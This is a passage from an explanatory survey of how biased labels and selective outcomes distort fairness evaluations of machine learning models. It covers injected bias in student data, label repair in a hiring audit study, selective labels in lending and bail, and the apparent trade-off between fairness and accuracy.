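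They made copies of the data with increasing levels of added bias, starting from none, and trained a neural network, a single decision tree and a random forest on them. Their main results are for the random forest, which was the most accurate and stable. They tested each model with no fairness intervention and with each of eight interventions. They excluded methods that build a fairness goal into training, because such methods can meet the goal by choosing the worst candidates from a minority instead of the best.

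### What each bias does to the scores

Legast and colleagues computed five measures on both the biased and the fair version of each test set. Label bias distorted accuracy, equalized odds and an inequality index that counts an undeserved pass as a benefit and an undeserved fail as a loss. It did not change the gap in positive predictions or a consistency measure, because neither uses labels. The consistency measure checks whether each person gets the same prediction as at least four of their five most similar neighbours.

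Selection bias distorted all five measures, although the errors were usually smaller than with label bias. Using a measure that ignores labels doesn't help, because selection changes who is in the test set. Suppose 48% of both men and women deserve to pass, and malicious selection removes half of the men who deserve to pass and half of the women who don't. Of those who remain, 32% of the men and 65% of the women deserve to pass. A perfect model therefore shows a 33-point gap in pass rates on this test set, even though it passes men and women at the same rate in the full population.

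The same effect changed the ranking of interventions. Under malicious selection in the science course, four procedures made the model fairer and more accurate on the complete test set, but on the biased test set they seemed to lower accuracy without narrowing the gap between groups. Two other procedures narrowed the gap on the biased test set, but on the complete test set they discriminated against women, the group that had been favoured.

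Label bias in the science course changed the ranking of the procedures in a similar way. The two that performed best on the fair labels looked poor on the biased ones. Both use reject option classification, which changes the least certain predictions to a pass for the disadvantaged group and a fail for the other group. One aims for demographic parity and the other for equal true positive rates. Massaging (relabeling borderline training cases in both groups), deleting the column for sex, and adjusting finished predictions to equalize odds all looked good on the biased labels. On the fair labels, all three were far less accurate than a model trained on unbiased data.

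This is probably partly because about 82% of the students on the course are men, who are subject to the penalty. Suppose the penalty halves the men's pass rate from 48% to 24% and leaves the women's at 48%. The overall rate is then about 28%. Massaging changes the same number of labels in each direction, so it keeps the overall rate and moves both groups to 28%. Men gain 4 points and women lose 20, although both deserve 48%. Deleting the column for sex has a similar effect, because the model then learns one standard for everybody from data in which most people faced the harsher one. Reject option classification can change the number of passes. Since most borderline students are men, most of its changes are probably from fail to pass.

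### Why selection bias often did little harm in training

Label bias in the training data made the unmodified models much less accurate and less fair. Selection bias often had almost no effect on them, even though it distorted the evaluation. Legast and colleagues found that the effect of selection bias depended on the type of selection, the amount of data and how well the features predicted the outcome.

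Random selection removes people without changing the relationship between features and results within each group. If the groups have equal pass rates, it mainly shrinks the dataset. Random selection made almost no difference in the two large Open University datasets. It had a slightly larger effect in the student data, partly because removing boys raised the overall pass rate.

Self-selection and malicious selection distort the relationship, but informative features can limit the effect on a model. If half of the passing men are missing, each man's odds of passing appear half as high. A 95% chance of passing then appears to be about 90%, and the model still predicts a pass. A 60% chance appears to be 43%, so the model predicts a fail. The prediction changes only for men with a true chance between 50% and 67%, and a dataset with very informative features contains few of them. If 90% of the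 passing men are missing, the upper end of this range rises to 91%, which is consistent with the finding that extreme selection harmed the models.

Legast and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the most informative features of the Open University data, such as how often students logged in. That left 9 of the 17 features. The models then relied more on sex, and both self-selection and malicious selection had a clear effect on fairness.

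In those harder versions of the data, leaving out men, the disadvantaged group, undid the damage from self-selection. A model trained only on women was overall at least as good as one trained on the complete data. This worked because there were many records of women and, by assumption, men with the same features had the same prospects. In the small student datasets, leaving out the boys did not restore the original performance. A university that suspects selection bias can't tell from its own records whether the groups are alike in this way, so discarding a whole group's data because of this result would be risky.

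### How the eight interventions compared

The next table gives Legast and colleagues' overall ratings, which are based on the fair test sets and leave out the most extreme bias levels. "Very good" means the results were close to those of a model trained on unbiased data. "Poor" means a neutral or mostly negative effect, and "harmful" means the procedure added considerable unfairness.

| Procedure | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
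|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Good | Very good | Very good |
| Massaging | Good | Harmful | Harmful |
| Deleting the group column | Good | Very good | Very good |
| Equalized odds adjustment | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Poor | Harmful | Harmful |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Very good | Harmful | Harmful |
| Reject option, equal true positive rates | Mixed | Mixed | Harmful |
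| Reject option, average odds | Mixed | Mixed | Poor |

Reweighing counts some training cases more than others until the groups have equal rates of positive labels. It does not change the labels, which is an advantage when they are correct and the only problem is which people are missing from the data. In that situation, massaging changes correct labels and adds label bias to data that had none.

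Massaging and reject option classification also rely on a prior assumption about which group needs help. Under self-selection, the disadvantaged people who remain in the data are unusually strong and already look better than the other group. Both methods can only change results in the disadvantaged group's favour, so they widen the gap.

The equalized odds adjustment compares error rates measured against biased data, so the model keeps some of the bias. Calibrated equalized odds, which is also meant to keep predicted probabilities accurate, did no better. It replaces some people's predictions with their group's average.

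The good results for reweighing conflict with those of Wick and colleagues, who found that it overcompensated under selection bias. Their data also contained 20% label bias, and they used logistic regression instead of a random forest. Legast and colleagues never combined two kinds of bias, although real records may well contain both, so their experiments can't show which difference matters.

How well deleting the group column works also depends on the data. It worked here because sex was almost unrelated to the labels in the original data, and Legast and colleagues expect it to work less well where other features reveal the group more clearly. In Baumann and colleagues' simulations, deleting the column sometimes made a model less fair when the features themselves contained measurement bias. If the data understate one group's salaries, for example, a model needs the group column to correct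 for this.

Some procedures also failed to produce a model for the balanced student data at higher bias levels, because one group had no positive or no negative predictions. The datasets differ in size, pass rate and share of men, so it is hard to say which of these caused a given difference in results. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which assumptions each procedure relies on, but a bank couldn't simply pick the highest-rated procedure.

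### Is injected bias too simple?

Lenders and Calders object in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* that simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. A related worry is that designers make up the data to suit their algorithm. For example, a designer who believes that discrimination lowers every woman's score by the same amount may write a method that adds this amount back, then test it on data made by subtracting that amount from women's scores. The method will appear to work very well, but only because it relies on the same assumption as the test data.

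Wick and colleagues' main results are open to this criticism because they made the groups equal and then tested methods that push predictions toward equality. To their credit, they state the assumption and report the COMPAS experiment in which it fails. Legast and colleagues tested mostly other researchers' procedures, but Calders, one of the three, had co-designed reweighing and massaging. They also chose datasets with small gaps between groups, which favours any procedure that aims for equal rates.

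Uniform penalties are also a poor model of prejudice. The formula subtracts the same number of points for every boy, however much he studies, but the volunteers who guessed the students' results gave undeserved fails far more often to students who studied little, both boys and girls. Wick and colleagues' equation allows for a more complicated formula, in which the penalty depends on study time or drinking, but each added detail would be another guess about how prejudice works unless it came from data on real decisions.

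The main reply is that researchers can vary bias and know it exactly only when they inject it. The volunteers' guesses contain a fixed amount of bias from a fixed mixture of causes, whereas Legast and colleagues could test each procedure across the whole range of label bias. In the balanced student data, for instance, reject option classification with a parity goal lowered accuracy when label bias was weak but was the best procedure overall when the bias was moderate or strong. A single human-labelled dataset would have shown only one of these results. Baumann and colleagues add that simulation can cover situations that may occur in practice but for which no data exist.

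Injection can also show how much a theoretical result depends on its assumptions. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, examined a theorem that applies when positive cases from a minority are missing from the training data. Under certain conditions, requiring equalized odds then leads back to the best classifier for the unbiased data, given unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues simulated data that met the conditions and counted how often the resulting model agreed with that best classifier. Agreement was about 84% with 300 training cases, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000, although the model had only seven parameters. With 3,000 cases, a model without any intervention did better if no more than a fifth of the minority's positive cases were missing. (They had also flipped 40% of all labels at random, which makes learning unusually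 hard. Cleaner data would probably require fewer cases.)

They then violated the conditions one at a time. When 80% of the majority but only 50% of the minority had a positive best prediction, agreement for the minority fell to about 42%, worse than a coin flip. The intervention also failed when random label errors were more common in one group than the other. Nobody could have separated these causes with a real dataset, because its error rates can't be changed while everything else stays fixed.

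Akpinar and colleagues call their injected biases highly simplified and warn against treating the results as proof that a method works or fails in practice. They also strongly recommend using their tool only on synthetic data unless the user thoroughly understands the biases already in the real data. That advice would rule out much of the work on COMPAS labels. It is probably too strict for comparing two methods under the same added error, but it is right for measuring how fair a model is to the real people in the data.

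Fish and colleagues defend simple injected bias as a minimum test, arguing that an algorithm that can't recover from mild random errors is unlikely to cope with anything worse. This is a good argument for testing a method on the kind of bias it is meant to correct. Massaging, for example, was never meant to correct self-selection, so failing under it doesn't make the method useless. Success on a simple formula is still weak evidence, especially if the method's designer wrote the formula. Using a simulator that somebody else built, such as Baumann and colleagues', reduces that problem, as does testing the method on at least one kind of bias that violates its assumptions.

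## Second labels from field experiments and later outcomes

Injected biases are invented, and the volunteers who guessed students' grades had no stake in the answer. Field experiments on hiring avoid both problems, because real employers make the decisions and researchers assign the protected trait at random. These experiments can measure quite precisely how much employers discriminate on average, but they can't show which rejections were due to discrimination, so a researcher who wants a second label for each applicant has to estimate it.

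Other second labels arise without an experiment, for example when a borrower repays a loan or a second examiner grades the same paper. These labels are real observations, but they are usually missing for some of the people who matter most for measuring accuracy.

### How an audit study measures discrimination

In an audit study, researchers send fictitious applicants to real decision-makers. The applicants are alike on average except for one trait, such as age or race, so a difference in how often they get a positive answer measures discrimination on that trait. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the design to labor-market experiments, most famously Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, which sent employers matched applications with distinctively white or black names. Researchers have recently used the same design to test language models that screen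 resumes.

Ordinary hiring records can't provide this measurement. If older applicants get fewer callbacks (invitations to an interview), the reason may be discrimination, a difference in qualifications, or both. In an audit study, the researchers assign qualifications to fictitious applicants, so the "we're all equal" assumption holds by design, but only for those applicants.

Sariola and colleagues use an experiment on age discrimination by Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), who sent 40,208 resumes to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. Applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. The callback rate was 18% lower for the middle group than for the youngest, and 35% lower for the oldest. Sariola and colleagues combine the two older groups:

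| Applicants | Callback | No callback | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 2,505 | 10,896 | 19% |
| Older | 3,587 | 21,945 | 14% |

The callback is the recorded label $Y$. Nobody can observe the ideal label, because each resume went out with only one age.

### Virtual twins and label repair

Sariola and colleagues estimate the missing answer with a method called virtual twins. They train a random forest to predict callbacks from the applicant's age group and the other features, such as typing speed, Spanish, volunteering and whether the resume has typos. The forest then makes two predictions for each applicant, one as a younger and one as an older person with the same features $x$. The estimated effect of being younger is the difference:

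$$\hat{\tau}(x) = \hat{P}(\text{callback} \mid x, \text{younger}) - \hat{P}(\text{callback} \mid x, \text{older}).$$

If the forest gives an applicant a 22% chance as a younger person and a 15% chance as an older one, the estimated effect is 7 percentage points.

The repair procedure uses these estimates to decide which labels to change. At each step it changes one younger applicant's callback to a rejection and one older applicant's rejection to a callback. It stops when the two groups have the same callback rate. The repaired labels serve as the reference label $Z$, but they are estimated rather than observed.

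The experiment provides good evidence about how many labels to change, but poor evidence about which ones. Based on the counts in the table, changing about 408 labels in each group would bring both callback rates to 15.6%. Together, these changes would affect 2.1% of all labels. They would turn about a sixth of the younger applicants' callbacks into rejections and fewer than 2% of the older applicants' rejections into callbacks.

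Even the figure of 816 discriminatory decisions rests on two assumptions. The first is that no employers prefer older workers. If some do, errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average, and the true number is higher. The second is that the total number of callbacks is fixed, as if employers had a limited number of interviews to give. Without discrimination, they might instead have treated everyone as they treated younger applicants, in which case about 1,190 older applicants should gain a callback and no younger applicant should lose one.

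The choice of individuals depends on how well the forest can predict callbacks, and it predicts them badly. A random forest trained on the raw data had an AUROC of 0.576, where 0.5 is chance. This is partly because the researchers made the resumes comparable, which left little for a model to learn. With such weak predictions, chance probably accounts for much of the size of the largest estimated effects.

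The type of resume may also distort the estimates. The extended version of the paper lists it among the classifier's features, with values such as "young", "middle" and "old". If the forest behind the virtual twins also uses it, changing an applicant's age group while leaving the resume type at "old" produces a combination that may be very rare in the data. The forest could then attribute part of the effect of age to the resume type and underestimate $\hat{\tau}$.

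### A rule that doesn't match its rationale

Sariola and colleagues want to correct the decisions in which age was decisive. They ask whether an older applicant would also have got a callback where a younger one did, and whether a younger applicant would have got one where an older one did not. In both cases, labels with a large $\hat{\tau}$ are suspect.

The printed algorithm follows this reasoning for younger applicants but not for older ones. It picks the younger applicant with the largest effect and the older applicant with the smallest. The forest predicts that an older applicant with a small or negative effect would do no better if they were younger, so age is an unlikely reason for the rejection. The extended version contains the same rule, which could be a misprint. Only the released code can show which rule the experiments used.

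The difference could affect the results. An older applicant with a very negative effect tends to have a high predicted chance of a callback as an older person. A classifier trained on similar data has probably accepted that applicant, so changing the label turns a false positive into a true positive. This lowers the older group's false positive rate and makes the classifier look more biased against older people. Picking older applicants with a large effect would mostly change the labels of people the classifier had rejected, which leaves the number of false positives almost unchanged.

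### How 40 labels can triple a fairness gap

The paper's main fairness measure is the false positive rate of younger applicants minus that of older applicants. A positive gap means that the classifier discriminates against older people, because younger applicants who shouldn't get a callback are more likely to get one anyway. A small example illustrates how strongly the measure can react to a few wrong labels:

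| Group | Labels | Negative labels | False positives | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Raw | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Older | Raw | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Younger | Repaired | 120 | 45 | 0.375 |
| Older | Repaired | 80 | 5 | 0.0625 |

The repair takes callbacks away from 20 younger applicants. The classifier had accepted 15 of them, so those 15 become false positives. The repair also gives callbacks to 20 older applicants. The classifier had accepted 15 of these, so those 15 stop being false positives. The gap rises from 0.1 to 0.3125 even though the classifier's predictions don't change.

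The size of this jump depends on the assumption that the classifier accepted 15 of the 20 people in each group. If it had accepted them at its usual rates of 30% and 20%, the new false positive rates would be 36/120 and 16/80, and the gap would still be 0.1. Wrong labels distort the measure when the classifier has learned to reproduce them, as in the covariance formula for accuracy.

### Models trained on equalized data

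Sariola and colleagues test a common intervention that randomly deletes older applicants without a callback from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. In the full dataset, this would remove about 6,300 people, a quarter of the older group. The remaining labels, including the wrong ones, do not change.

To compare models fairly, the researchers rank the test cases by score and count the top 16% as accepted, which matches the overall callback rate. The results for the random forest are averages over five test sets:

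| Training data | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 0.038 |
| Equalized | Raw | −0.031 |
| Equalized | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

After equalizing the data, the model appears to favor older applicants slightly when tested on the raw labels, but it still discriminates against them when tested on the repaired labels. Training on repaired labels cut the gap by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017, but lowered the AUROC by about a point.

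The neural network had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.59, and a larger gap of 0.095 when trained on equalized data and scored on repaired labels. The "≈ 10% disparity" in the paper's abstract refers to this model. Sariola and colleagues suggest that more flexible models may be more susceptible to label bias. This is plausible, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for it.

They then doubled the discrimination by deleting older applicants who had received callbacks until the difference in callback rates reached 10 points. The equalized random forest had a gap of −0.038 on raw labels and 0.133 on repaired ones. With repaired training data, the gap was only 0.049, but AUROC was about 2.1 points lower.

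We shouldn't take these sizes at face value, partly because the comparison lacks a model trained on raw data and scored on repaired labels, the lower baseline that a dual-label evaluation needs. Without it, we can't tell whether equalizing the data helped. For instance, equalizing would have roughly halved the gap on repaired labels if the unmodified model's gap were 0.08, but would have had no effect if it were 0.04.

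The reported changes are also larger than the callback counts seem to allow. With 408 corrections per group, the younger group's false positive rate can rise by at most 408/11,304, or 0.036, even if the classifier accepted every corrected applicant. The older group's rate can fall by at most 408/21,537, or 0.019. The gap can change by at most 0.055, but the reported change is 0.073. When discrimination is doubled, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.114, but the reported change is 0.171. Either the procedure changed more labels than equal callback rates require, or the evaluations differed in something besides the labels. Within the limit, the gap could still change sign, but it could not reach 0.042.

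The last row of the table has the same weakness as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' scores on repaired test labels. The same procedure produced both the training and test labels, which gives the model an advantage whether or not the repairs are correct.

The accuracy figures also show how weak the classifiers are. The random forest was 77.6% accurate and the neural network 78.3%, while rejecting everybody would be about 84% accurate. The study is good evidence that the choice of test labels can reverse a verdict about fairness, but much weaker evidence of how large the remaining discrimination is.

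### When the applicants are no longer equal

The original experiment distributed Spanish, a skill that raises the chance of a callback, evenly across ages. To imitate real applicant pools, which aren't balanced the way an audit study is, Sariola and colleagues deleted resumes until Spanish was more common among younger applicants. In the most extreme version, 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke it.

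In that version, the random forest trained on equalized data had a gap of −0.08 on raw labels and 0.145 on repaired ones. The neural network's gaps were −0.11 and 0.27. An auditor using the raw labels would conclude that the network discriminates against younger applicants, while the repaired labels suggest much stronger discrimination against older ones.

But the deletions remove the justification for the repaired labels. The procedure equalizes callback rates because the audit study made the groups equally qualified, and after the deletions they no longer are. An employer who ignored age and valued Spanish would now call back more younger applicants. The repair also treats this difference as discrimination, so part of the 0.27 may reflect the difference in Spanish. Repairing the labels before deleting any resumes would have avoided the problem.

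*Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025), a summary of doctoral research, describes a similar experiment in which the difference added between groups is a real difference in qualifications, which it calls "justified bias". It reports that popular fairness methods designed to equalize outcomes began to create discrimination when this difference was present. The same objection applies to a repair that always adjusts labels until callback rates are equal.

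### Pairs of labels that already exist

In many fields, somebody makes a decision, and a better-informed answer comes later or from someone else. A researcher can use the decision as $Y$ and the better-informed answer as $Z$ without estimating either.

| Setting | Recorded label $Y$ | Reference label $Z$ | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | The bank's decision | Whether the borrower repaid | Outcomes for refused applicants |
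| Bail | The judge's decision | Whether the defendant returned to court | Outcomes for people kept in jail |
| Health care | Cost of care | How ill the patient was | Illnesses that nobody diagnosed |
| Grading | Grade from the student's own teacher | Grade from an examiner who doesn't know the student | Often, two grades for the same work |
| Census | Job or income in an earlier census | Job or income in a later, less biased one | Both labels for the same person |
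| Content moderation | An ordinary reviewer's decision | An expert's decision | Expert decisions on most posts |

A later outcome may itself be biased, which is a separate problem. Even an unbiased outcome is of limited use if the decision determines who has one.

### Outcomes that only approved people have

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this problem its name and used bail as its example, since nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists many other cases, including medical tests, child welfare, student placement, financial audits and wildlife conservation.

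The lack of outcomes for refused applicants is a particular problem for measuring discrimination. Everyone with an outcome has the recorded label "approved", so the two labels disagree only when the bank lent to someone who defaulted. Wrongful refusals, the errors that a fairness intervention should correct, never appear in the data.

Training on the outcomes alone doesn't avoid the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such a model predicts something narrower than its users think. They want to know how likely any applicant is to repay, but the model estimates this only for applicants whom a loan officer already thought likely to repay. Once the model makes the decisions itself, the problem reinforces itself. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), each new model determines whose outcomes the decision-maker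 sees next, because only people above its threshold are accepted. If an early model underrates a group, the outcomes that would correct the error may never be observed.

The decision can also change the outcome. A borrower may default because the bank charged a high interest rate, and would have repaid a cheaper loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that arguments about cash bail depend on this kind of effect, for example whether having to pay improves people's later behavior or only punishes the poor. When the decision affects the outcome, the outcome under one decision is not a reliable guide to the outcome under another.

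### What can be known without the missing outcomes

Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and a model correctly predicts repayment or default for 528 of the 600. The model could be right about any number of the other 400, from none to all. Its unbiased accuracy is therefore between 52.8% and 92.8%, and more data on approved borrowers would not narrow that range.

Assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the model would accept 150 of the 400 refused applicants and refuse the other 250. If between 50% and 90% of each group would have repaid, the model is correct for between 100 and 260 of the 400. Its accuracy across all applicants is then between 62.8% and 78.8%. That range is still too wide to rank most interventions, but readers can see the assumption and dispute it.

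Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two ways to do this, both starting with a model of repayment fitted to the approved applicants. One uses the model's predictions only for people without an outcome. The other uses them for everyone, so even a known default is replaced by an estimated probability. The paper notes that without further assumptions, the data don't determine a model's average error or any fairness measure that depends on the outcome.

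Loan officers know things that the record leaves out, so approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features may repay at different rates. Reject inference usually assumes that the rates are equal. Suppose loan officers approve applicants with good references and refuse otherwise identical ones without them. If the first group repays 90% of the time and the second 70%, reject inference assigns 90% to both. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values when the decision-maker has such private information. To get a single value, it has to assume that approval carries no extra information once the features are known, and that applicants with any given features have some chance of approval.

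Another approach relies on agreement between experts. If loan officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, the researcher treats the refusal as the true label and uses observed outcomes in other cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests this in simulations based on a child maltreatment hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Because the data were simulated, the researchers could score every case against the true answer. Combining the two kinds of label worked best in all but the method's known failure case.

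This solution has a serious drawback for a dual-label dataset. Officers may agree to refuse applicants because the applicants really are bad risks, or because the officers share a prejudice. Using their refusals as $Z$ makes the two labels identical in the cases where a shared prejudice would be strongest, so a model that copies the prejudice scores perfectly on those cases.

Differences between decision-makers are more useful. If defendants are assigned to judges roughly at random, a researcher can start with the people released by the most lenient judge, since few of that judge's defendants have missing outcomes. Suppose that judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 70 of 100, of whom 14 fail to return. The model then removes the 20 people it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. If 9 of the remaining 70 fail to return, the model has done better than the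 strict judge at the same release rate, and all 70 outcomes were observed. Outcomes are still missing for the ten defendants the lenient judge kept in jail, and the method gives a comparison of failure rates instead of a second label for each person. It also needs comparable cases across decision-makers, which a bank with one set of rules may not have.

The most direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. If a bank approves 5% of them, the weighting formula for partial samples applies. The bank has to accept more defaults to get this information. A judge can hardly release people at random, and a doctor can't withhold treatment to see what happens.

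For such cases, researchers have recently turned to expert guesses. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers the prediction of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are observed. If doctors end a patient's life support, for example, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers asked experts to judge what would have happened and used those judgments as the true label, whereas human guesses were the biased label in the student dataset. They evaluate models separately on patients with certain outcomes and patients with only a guess, which is sensible because a single average would hide how much of the score depends on opinion.

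### Cost and need

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed a health care algorithm that used costs to estimate illness. Its data avoid this kind of censoring because both labels are available for every patient. The recorded label is the patient's cost, and the reference label is the patient's need, which a researcher can measure from the health record. Bakalar and colleagues cite the algorithm as a case where better machine learning was enough to fix the unfairness, because a model that predicts need more accurately also treats black patients better.

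Neither quantity is a yes-or-no label, so the researcher has to choose cutoffs. If a program has room for 100 patients, $Y$ could be positive for the 100 most expensive patients and $Z$ for the 100 sickest. The cost label then wrongly includes as many patients as it wrongly leaves out, because both labels are positive for exactly 100 patients.

Missing information is less obvious in health records than in loan data. A health record contains only diagnosed illnesses, and patients with poor access to care see fewer doctors and get fewer tests. If low spending and missed diagnoses have the same cause, the reference label shares some of the recorded label's bias, and the measured difference between the two labels is too small.

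### Blind grading and older censuses

A teacher's grade on an essay can serve as $Y$, and a blind examiner's grade on the same essay as $Z$. The teacher knows who wrote the essay, while the examiner sees only a candidate number and so has less opportunity to favor anyone. Every student has both grades, which makes this a better design than loans or bail, where a refusal can prevent the outcome from being observed.

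The teacher's grade and the blind grade often cover different work, such as a year of lessons and a final exam. A student who participates well but panics in exams will get a higher grade from the teacher even without favoritism. If this is more common among girls than boys, the difference between the grades will look like bias against boys. Blinding can fail when handwriting or the content of an essay reveals who wrote it. A single blind grade also contains random error, so having two blind examiners grade each essay would show how much of the disagreement with the teacher is noise.

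Census data offer a weaker substitute. A researcher can train a model on a census taken when employers kept women out of many well-paid jobs, then test it on one from a later, less biased period. No person in the data has both labels, so the share of wrong labels is unknown and the formula connecting recorded and unbiased accuracy doesn't apply. The economy also changes between censuses. A model may do badly on the later data because typing pools have closed or more people have degrees, and a fairness intervention may seem to help because it happens to move predictions in the same direction as those changes.

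### Ordinary reviewers and experts

Some organizations produce pairs of labels as part of quality control. In Bakalar and colleagues' example from an online platform, reviewers decide whether posts break a rule against bullying, and an expert on the written rule judges some of the same posts to provide reference labels. Comparing the two labels can show that reviewers apply the rule unevenly, but not that the rule itself is unfair. Dong and colleagues mention a similar pairing for news stories, which both crowd workers and professional fact-checkers label.

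Bakalar and colleagues advise against comparing the reviewers' error rates across groups. Many posts are birthday greetings that nobody would remove, so a group that posts more greetings has a lower false positive rate even if the reviewers apply the same standard to every group. Bakalar and colleagues instead estimate how certain reviewers need to be before they remove a post.

They borrow a model from psychology called signal detection theory. It assumes that each post gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is, and that the reviewer removes the post if the impression exceeds a threshold $t$. Impressions follow one bell curve for harmless posts and another, shifted by a distance $d'$, for posts that break the rule. The two error rates determine both numbers:

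$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad d' = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR}),$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If a share $\phi$ of the group's posts break the rule, the probability that a post exactly at the threshold does so is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\exp\left(-t\,d'+d'^2/2\right)}.$$

Suppose reviewers remove 5% of harmless posts and miss 20% of rule-breaking posts in each of two groups. Then $t$ is 1.64 and $d'$ is 2.49 for both groups. If 10% of the first group's posts break the rule, reviewers remove a post once it has about a 23% chance of breaking the rule. If 30% of the second group's posts do, reviewers remove a post only once that chance reaches 54%. The reviewers are therefore much stricter with the first group, even though their error rates are the same for both.

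The method depends on the two bell curves, and Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that it gives wrong answers if posts fall into three kinds, such as clearly harmless, clearly bad and ambiguous. A small $d'$ is also hard to interpret, because a group's posts may be difficult to judge or reviewers may not take the time to understand them.

Sariola plans to use appeals in a similar way. Judges often set bond, the sum a defendant must pay to be released, in one to three minutes, and some defendants later ask for a review. The first amount would be the recorded label, and a change on review would suggest that it was unfair. The second labels would be real decisions about real defendants, but defendants who never ask for a review would have none. Defendants with good lawyers are probably more likely to ask.

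## Does fairness still cost accuracy on the second label?

Most benchmarks of fairness interventions find that fairer models are less accurate. Defrance and colleagues found this in a US census task, predicting who has public health insurance. One method they tested, error parity, sets a separate threshold for each group. As they tightened the permitted gap in positive predictions between groups from 0.5 to 0.1, the method's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 77.5%.

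If accuracy means recorded accuracy, this follows almost by construction. Suppose people with certain features have a chance $q$ of a recorded yes. The most accurate prediction for them is yes if $q$ is above one half and no otherwise, and changing it lowers recorded accuracy among them by $|2q-1|$. A fairness constraint only rules out some models, so the best model that satisfies it can't beat the best model overall. (A constraint can still help in practice, because a model trained on limited data may be far from the best one.)

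The effect on unbiased accuracy depends instead on the chance $p$ that these people have a positive reference label. Changing their prediction from no to yes changes unbiased accuracy among them by $2p-1$. In the earlier example of a firm that wrongly refuses 40% of a group's qualified applicants, some people had a 70% chance of being qualified but only a 42% chance of a recorded acceptance. Accepting them lowers recorded accuracy among these applicants by 16 points but raises unbiased accuracy by 40 points.

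Favier and colleagues therefore call the trade-off false, and cite Wick and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Dutta and colleagues for the same view. An intervention can lower accuracy on the recorded labels without lowering real accuracy, but whether it raises real accuracy depends on whose predictions it changes.

### Ten interventions on the student data

Defrance and colleagues included the student data, with its human guesses and exam results, in their ABCFair benchmark. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer on the guesses and applied ten interventions. Four change the training data, five change the training itself, and one, error parity, adjusts the finished predictions. They ran each method at several strengths and averaged the results over five random splits.

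As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the exam results. Defrance and colleagues call this rise a synergy between accuracy and fairness, and add that the methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the exam results. The paper shows these results in a chart but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

This is good evidence that the choice of label can reverse the apparent trade-off. It is weaker evidence that the interventions identified the students the guessers underrated, because simply passing more students produces the same pattern. The next table uses the ranking labels, the version of the guesses from Lenders and Calders's own benchmark, with some labels changed at random. The relative gap is ABCFair's measure of how far either sex's pass rate is from the overall rate.

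| Change to the guessed labels | Relative gap | Agreement with guesses | Accuracy on exam results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Half of all fails become passes | 0.05 | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Everyone passes | 0 | 66.8% | 82.6% |

Each step makes the predictions fairer, less accurate on the guesses and more accurate on the exam results, even though no students have been assessed. This is because 56% of the students labelled "fail" had passed. Defrance and colleagues don't state which rule they used to turn guesses into labels, but the pass-fail rule leads to the same pattern, since 71% of its "fail" labels are wrong.

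The volunteers overestimated grades for both sexes, yet 33.2% of the ranking labels are fails, while only 17.4% of the students failed the exam. This is because the ranking rule fails the bottom two of every eight students, however high their guessed grades. The middle four apparently keep their exam results, which adds some more fails. Under the pass-fail rule, the guessed pass rate of 80.1% is close to the true 82.6%, but the volunteers were poor at predicting which students would fail.

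Predicted pass rates and AUROC within each sex would show how much of ABCFair's gain came from predicting that more students would pass and how much from ranking them better.

### Why an earlier benchmark found the opposite

In Lenders and Calders's benchmark on the same students, massaging and exponentiated gradient reduction narrowed the gap between boys and girls but lowered accuracy on the exam results. Different methods can explain only part of the conflict with ABCFair, because ABCFair also includes exponentiated gradient reduction. The type of model is unlikely to explain it, since both studies used small neural networks.

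The direction in which a method closes the gap could matter much more. Equalizing the guessed pass rates takes 76 changes if each one switches a boy from fail to pass or a girl from pass to fail. The next table compares three ways of making these changes, again with students picked at random.

| Changes to the ranking labels | Agreement with guesses | Accuracy on exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 76 boys from fail to pass | 91.1% | 80.1% |
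| 38 boys from fail to pass, 38 girls from pass to fail | 91.1% | 75.4% |
| 76 girls from pass to fail | 91.1% | 70.7% |

All three satisfy demographic parity and agree equally well with the guesses, but their accuracy on the exam results differs by more than nine percentage points. Accuracy on the exam results was 78.6% before the changes, so the same amount of fairness could come with either a gain or a loss in accuracy.

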